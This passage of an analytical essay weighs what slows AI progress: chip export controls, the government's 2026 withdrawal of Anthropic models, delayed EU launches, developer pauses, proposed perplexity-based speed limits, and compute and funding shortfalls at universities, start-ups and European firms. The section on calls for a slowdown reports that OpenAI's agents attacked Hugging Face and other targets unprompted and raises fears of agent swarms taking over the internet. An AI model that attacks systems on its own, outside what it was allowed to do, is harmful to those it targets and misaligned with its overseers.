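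Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November is meant to close this route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

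The limit of 750 chips is very low. If a chip does 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 percent of that, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. The 10,000 H200s that some companies received would need almost ten months, and 100,000 would need about one month. Many leading models require fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A Chinese company with 100,000 good chips could therefore complete the final run, and the shortage would mainly limit its experiments and its capacity to serve customers.

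Chinese developers say compute holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans, not money, were his company's problem. In its late 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to less training compute. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If the rule cut off all the rented capacity, and China's compute otherwise grew 2.6-fold a year like the world's, Chinese developers would need three to four months to return to their previous level.

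Such complaints are also a way of lobbying against the rules, but the companies' actions support the complaints. They wanted far more chips than Washington would license, even with a 25 percent tariff, and they have worked hard to get around the bans. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had been trained on banned Blackwell chips, citing numerical patterns in the weights that the developers published.

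Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, so that lag amounts to a roughly 4- to 15-fold difference in effective compute. It is unknown how much of the lag the export controls caused, since China might have trailed without them, and smuggled or rented chips have narrowed the gap.

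The chip export controls probably made little difference to frontier progress as a whole, because American companies lead and the controls don't restrict them. The controls may even have helped those companies slightly, because memory is scarce and memory that doesn't go into chips for China can go into chips for American data centers.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, some people concluded that export controls on chips had backfired. They argued that having few chips had forced developers to find methods that needed less computing power, and that they had nearly caught up as a result.

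Amodei disputed this in an interview the next month. He accepted that DeepSeek had made important innovations but said its costs were about what anyone should have expected. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he estimated that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model released nine months after its rival should cost about a third as much, whether or not its developer is short of chips. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But his argument can be checked against other companies' costs, and his rate is well within the range of estimates for software progress.

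A shortage of compute surely affected which problems Chinese researchers worked on. DeepSeek focused on saving compute, as the "camels and hippos" test predicts for a developer with little of it. But American developers have been short of chips too, and they can copy any method DeepSeek publishes and run it on more hardware. If DePue is right about the Blackwell chips, the best Chinese models are also weaker evidence than people thought of what a developer can do without those chips.

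### The June withdrawal and the licensing debate

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, after phone calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Some critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

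On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

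In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

OpenAI faced similar pressure over GPT-5.6. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first offer the model only to a small group of users vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default". The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, who said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

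Critics with quite different politics call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created an involuntary approval system, as the paper's author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion.

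The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Anthropic, though, did need a licence to export the two models for 18 days, until the letter that ended the episode told the company it no longer needed one. The government's feud with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March, could explain the order but not the treatment of OpenAI.

Under a normal licensing system, applicants know what they have to do and how long a decision takes. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. The criticism is fair for the June order, which removed models customers were already using.

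RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warns that these limits threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. Restricting GPT-5.6 to vetted users delayed its public release, but OpenAI could still use the model to build the next one. The Anthropic order went further by taking the company's best tools away from some of its researchers. But even if every researcher had worked at half speed for the full 19 days, Anthropic would have lost less than ten days of progress, and the affected researchers could still use older Claude models.

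### Late releases in Europe

European rules have also delayed products. Four cases from 2023 to 2025 show how much the length and the reasons varied.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, in the US and Britain | July 2023, about 4 months later | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025, about 18 months later | The same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
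| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025, about 5 months later | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | "Unpredictable" European regulation |

Data protection and competition law were the main causes of these delays. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, so they can't have directly caused any of the delays, although companies may have worried about them in advance.

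Companies' explanations for delays also deserve some suspicion. Apple said that the competition law could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had in effect admitted that its AI features would shut out competitors. But the delay to Google's Bard in Europe led to changes, as Google gave users more information and control over their data before the launch.

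These delays had almost no effect on frontier development. Europeans could use GPT-4 and GPT-5 as soon as Americans could, and the delayed releases were mostly consumer products built on existing models. The Llama exclusion applied to developers and companies based in the EU, but people there could still use finished products that contained the models. Google and Meta fund their AI with advertising, and losing some European users for a few months reduced their revenue only slightly.

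### The calls for a slowdown

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

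Under his plan, developers would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which might require the American government to waive antitrust law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others check what a company does is different from slowing down. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same promise, has yet given evaluators the full access an employee has.

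Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The opposition came from governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

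Many developers want to slow down, but each fears losing customers, investors and researchers if it goes first, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Their policies reflect this fear. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risks are under control, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi).

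### Has any developer actually slowed down?

OpenAI has slowed its own AI development, at least for short periods. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, and many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

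Some of the slowdown continues after training resumes, because OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the inference it covers. The same chips can therefore do about a sixth less of that work.

On 25 September OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with no date for restarting. Four days later it released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). A company can sell a finished model while it stops training the next, but customers would hardly have noticed the pause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible but hard to check.

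Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

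Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can verify the new one. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, well before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The earlier disclosure makes the delay less newsworthy but more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

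Amodei says Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos from February to June, which probably lost it a good part of its lead of several months. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research during that time.

| Action | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|
| American chip export controls | An input, mainly for Chinese developers | Since October 2022 |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Use in one country | About 4 weeks in 2023 |
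| Late EU launches | Release in one region | About 4 to 18 months |
| Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos | Release | February to June 2026 |
| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Use, including by some of Anthropic's staff | 19 days |
| OpenAI's first pause | Development | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause | Development | No restart date announced at the time |
| Anthropic's postponed pre-training | Development | At least 6 weeks |

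Only the cases in the last three rows directly delayed the development of frontier models, though refused permits for data centres also delay an input, computing power. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 14 points a year, so a developer that made no progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind, and six weeks would put it 1.6 points behind. These are upper limits, because both companies kept working on other things. The leading models are only a few points apart, so a company could lose its rank through such a pause without the industry's pace changing much.

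METR's study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast from August to October as it had before, so Anthropic's September call had not yet slowed its own progress. The postponed training run came too late to affect this result, so the study doesn't show that postponing it had no effect.

### Agreeing on a speed limit

If nobody wants to go first, developers could agree on a limit that applies to all of them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He expects AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain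 in control of the future*, they propose requiring developers to show they can still monitor their models before they pass the first limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

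A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over a limit on training compute because it would cover gains from better methods as well as from more chips. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

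Kaplan's main objection, published on 4 December, is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss at all. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
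| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers would game the measure or put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways developers didn't intend.

These figures are a convincing argument against using perplexity as the only limit. But OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and its pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would affect the models now in development more than it would have affected o1 or o3. Kaplan's argument also weakens the case that Anthropic's own delay set the company back much. If reinforcement learning can add so much to an existing model, postponing pre-training by six weeks may delay progress by less than six weeks.

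Kaplan would combine measures including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. On a 26-week cycle, as in the earlier example, that would cut the pace by at most 25 to 33 percent, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut it by at most 7 percent.

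The draft SAFE AI Act, which has only one Republican backer, would let regulators limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but the regulators would face the same disagreement over what to measure. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on capability because an inspector with access to a company's records can check a date. The inspector would still have to judge which research counts as safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts.

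## Do universities, start-ups and European firms face the same limits?

Waiting periods and capability limits would apply to a few companies that spend billions of dollars a year on chips. Most people who work with AI are at universities, start-ups and ordinary firms, and often lack resources that a frontier developer can buy.

### Universities

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic researchers in April 2024 about which AI chips they could use. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, most of them doctoral students. They typically had four chips for a few days at a time, and only a tenth had access to H100s, then the newest type. Two-thirds rated their institution's computing cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for a turn, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines.

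Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting more chips. A university could buy a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for under $200,000, while renting one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The sample is small, and the team recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers unhappy with their chips may have been more likely to answer. In Georgetown's larger 2022 survey, more respondents said they would hire people than said they would buy compute. Both results can be right, because much AI research needs few chips. But four A100s at full rated speed would take more than 2,500 years to do 10^26 operations, so nobody at a typical university can train a frontier model.

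Researchers have adapted to limited compute. Between 70 and 80 percent used their chips for work such as running finished models, adjusting them or training small ones, and 57 percent analysed how models work. Only 17 percent trained language or vision models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion adjustable values. The "camels and hippos" test predicts this pattern where compute is scarce.

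Researchers can make up for having fewer chips, to some extent, by training for longer. Pythia-1B, a small language model, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With ordinary settings, four A100 chips would need 41 days, but Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 by testing combinations of known time-saving and memory-saving methods. A version about seven times as large would still take 170 days on the same four chips, which is too long for most doctoral projects.

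Researchers can also use small experiments to check why a large model works. Controlled experiments showed that the training objective of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model that matches images with text, contributed less to its success than researchers had thought. A company in a hurry has little reason to run such tests, and a university can run them without a frontier model.

### Public computing programmes

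American researchers can apply for computing time from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Congress has not yet put the programme into law, although senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to do so, as MeriTalk reports.

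In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center received $35 million over five years to run NAIRR (Bruch 2026). The money pays for management and coordination, not for research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award averages $7 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in about an hour and a half.

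The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators, and its partners' combined capacity was about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. If the NSF counts operations the way chipmakers do for AI, this capacity equals about 3,800 H100s. Shared equally, it would give each team about four chips, as many as a typical academic in the 2024 survey already had. The programme therefore mainly helps people at poorly equipped institutions and does much less to narrow the gap with companies.

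European governments have built larger shared machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A project with sole use of it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in roughly four months, but climate scientists, physicists and many others use it too. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, unless its chips were much faster than H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that Swiss universities were due to share about 10,000 H100s, so academics in a small, rich country can have more computing power than many of their American counterparts.

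### Start-ups

Start-ups that train large models are short of compute mostly because they are short of money. At Amazon's 2024 price, $10 million would rent about 600 A100s for a year. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of 10^26. Newer chips do more per dollar, but a frontier model would still be far beyond the budget of nearly any young company. The exceptions, such as Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, have famous founders who raised a billion dollars or more.

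Most start-ups build products on models others have trained, so they need far fewer chips. Surveys differ on what holds these companies back.

Regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens ranked first among companies' challenges in Eurobarometer 559, according to WUSME's *SMEs’ challenges and business environment_news from Eurobarometer 559*. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey of 13,000 EU companies for the European Commission, and the results were published in July 2025. Only about 650 of the companies (5 percent) were start-ups, and most of those probably don't build AI. The main barriers to selling abroad were VAT rules and permits, which are unrelated to AI laws. The survey's top answer supports a programme the Commission was promoting to simplify EU law, but the Commission had also proposed many of the rules that firms complained about, so its interests are mixed.

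A lack of skills is the most common obstacle to using AI among venture-backed firms, according to *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues. The paper uses a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the European Commission. Of the venture-backed firms that used little or no AI, 39 percent lacked people with AI skills and 31 percent had incompatible systems, while only 9 percent worried about privacy and ethics. The ECB doesn't sell or regulate AI, so it has little stake in the answer. But probably only a small part of the sample had venture capital, and the question was about using AI, not about building an AI company.

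Neither result shows how founders of AI companies would rank compute against funding, staff and compliance. It would be better to ask founders what they would buy first if their budget doubled, as Georgetown asked researchers.

### Firms that considered AI and decided against it

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies with at least ten employees whether they use AI. Those that considered it but don't use it can give several reasons. The 2025 figure for cost comes from AI World, and the other 2025 figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce. The October 2026 row comes from a survey of small and medium-sized companies done for the Commission and summarised in EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026).

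| Survey and group | Lack of expertise | Legal uncertainty | Privacy | Cost | AI not useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat 2025, firms that considered AI but don't use it | 70% | 54% | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| The same answers as a share of all firms | 8% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| ECB, December 2025, firms with little or no AI use | 25% | – | 19%, including ethics | 9% | 16% |
| Eurobarometer, October 2026, small and medium-sized firms | 48% | 49% | – | 50% | – |

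The first two rows come from the same answers. Only 11.1 percent of firms had considered AI but were not using it, so 70 percent of that group is about 8 percent of all firms. Another 20 percent used AI, which leaves about 69 percent that had neither used nor considered it. Eurostat didn't ask the firms in this last group, the largest, why they weren't using AI.

The wording of the questions also affects the ranking. Cost came first in October 2026, but by only one or two points. That survey included software for managing staff, where employment and privacy law matter a lot, which may explain why legal uncertainty scored so high. The ECB asked whether AI's costs exceeded its benefits, a stricter test than whether it seemed expensive, and only 9 percent said yes.

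The obstacles firms report do not show how much each one limits their adoption of AI. The four most common reasons in the Eurostat row add up to 215 percent, so firms named more than two of them on average. A firm that lacks expertise and worries about the law may still not adopt AI once the law is clear. Some respondents may never have looked into the rules they cite.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the obstacles that firms named with how many firms used AI, across 24 industries in 15 EU countries. They combined lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and "not useful" into one measure, which they call mismatch. In 2025, extensive use of AI (firms using at least three types) was 0.27 standard deviations lower in industries where mismatch was one standard deviation higher. Cost had no significant connection with use that year, and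 neither did a combined measure of legal, privacy and ethical worries, even though over half of Eurostat's group named legal uncertainty. In the averages for 2021 to 2024, by contrast, cost and the legal and ethical worries were associated with less use, and mismatch was not.

This fits the idea that the binding constraint changes over time. Early on, firms may have worried about the price and legality of an unfamiliar technology, and later about whether they could make it work. But Cette and colleagues warn that the cause could also run the other way, because firms that try AI discover which skills they lack. Complaints about expertise rose as adoption rose. The result held when the team replaced each country's complaints with the average from other countries, which makes reverse causation less likely without ruling it out. Mismatch also includes firms that see no use for AI, and training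 courses wouldn't help them.

An experiment in the ECB survey provides stronger evidence about a different obstacle, firms' mistaken beliefs about their competitors. About 80 percent of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, and the average error was about 18 percentage points. When researchers told firms the true figure, the firms raised their own planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points, though the experiment didn't measure whether they carried out those plans. Firms couldn't have named this obstacle themselves because they didn't know they were wrong.

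### Why Europe lags

In a September 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, former ECB president Mario Draghi argued that European start-ups struggle to grow because they face 27 national markets with different rules. As a result, investors have fewer large companies to fund, and many successful start-ups leave. Close to 30 percent of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi also blamed burdensome regulation and electricity prices two to three times as high as in the United States.

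Energy prices are probably the least important of these for AI, since even expensive electricity costs far less than the chips that use it. Long waits for grid connections, as in Amsterdam and Frankfurt, are a bigger problem for data centres.

For European firms, growth capital looks like a more important limit than regulation. Bentata and Bouzou report that in 2024 private investors put $29 billion into AI in the United States and $1.5 billion into AI in Europe. These figures seem to cover only generative AI, since the Stanford index they come from puts all American private investment in AI at $109 billion. The number of new AI companies differed much less, with 1,143 in the United States and 447 in Europe. That gap would probably be larger if Europe's main problem were rules that stopped people from founding companies. However, much of the American money goes to a few developers such as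 OpenAI and Anthropic, so the funding gap is partly a result of Europe's lag rather than a cause of it.

Europe has plenty of savings. Draghi noted that households in the EU saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States. The question is why the money doesn't go into new companies at home. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that Europe's reliance on banks is a poor fit for AI, which often requires long-term investment in software and skills. A bank can't easily seize these if a loan goes bad. But investors would also put their money elsewhere if Europe had few promising AI companies. Evidence that European start-ups earn their investors unusually high returns would point to a shortage of capital instead.

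How much AI rules hold European firms back is the most disputed question. Europe's funding gap was already huge in 2024, before the AI Act's main duties applied, though Bentata and Bouzou fear that the Act will make Europe fall further behind. EU-wide rules also can't explain the differences within Europe. Denmark's firms use AI more than the American average, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, while only 5 percent of Romanian firms use it. Older rules may matter more. Cette and colleagues found that industries with high staff turnover used AI less where laws on hiring and firing were strict.

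Draghi's causes also overlap, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributes. Different national rules help fragment the market, and a fragmented market gives investors less reason to fund start-ups. Tomić and Dragičević tried to work out the contributions for research spending, but the shares they estimated were too unreliable to settle the matter.

Since Draghi's report, the EU has moved faster on changing its rules than on increasing investment. It has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the Commission is reviewing all the EU's digital laws. Meyers and de Streel advise being suspicious when large incumbents call for deregulation that smaller, younger firms oppose. There is little sign that investment is catching up. Digital investment made up about 13 percent of all investment in the euro area by 2025, compared with 27 percent in the United States.

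| Actor | Likely binding constraint | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers who study large models | Compute | Moderate: the survey was small, but the gap in chips is enormous |
| Other university AI researchers | Skilled people | Weak: stated preferences from 2022 |
| Start-ups that train large models | Money, mostly to pay for compute | Moderate: it follows from chip prices, not from founders' answers |
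| Start-ups that build on existing models | Possibly skilled staff | Weak: surveys disagree and few respondents build AI |
| European firms that could use AI | Expertise, suitable data and compatible systems | Moderate: surveys and adoption data agree for 2025, but the direction of cause is uncertain |
| European developers of frontier models | Growth capital | Weak to moderate: the funding gap is large but partly a result of the lag |
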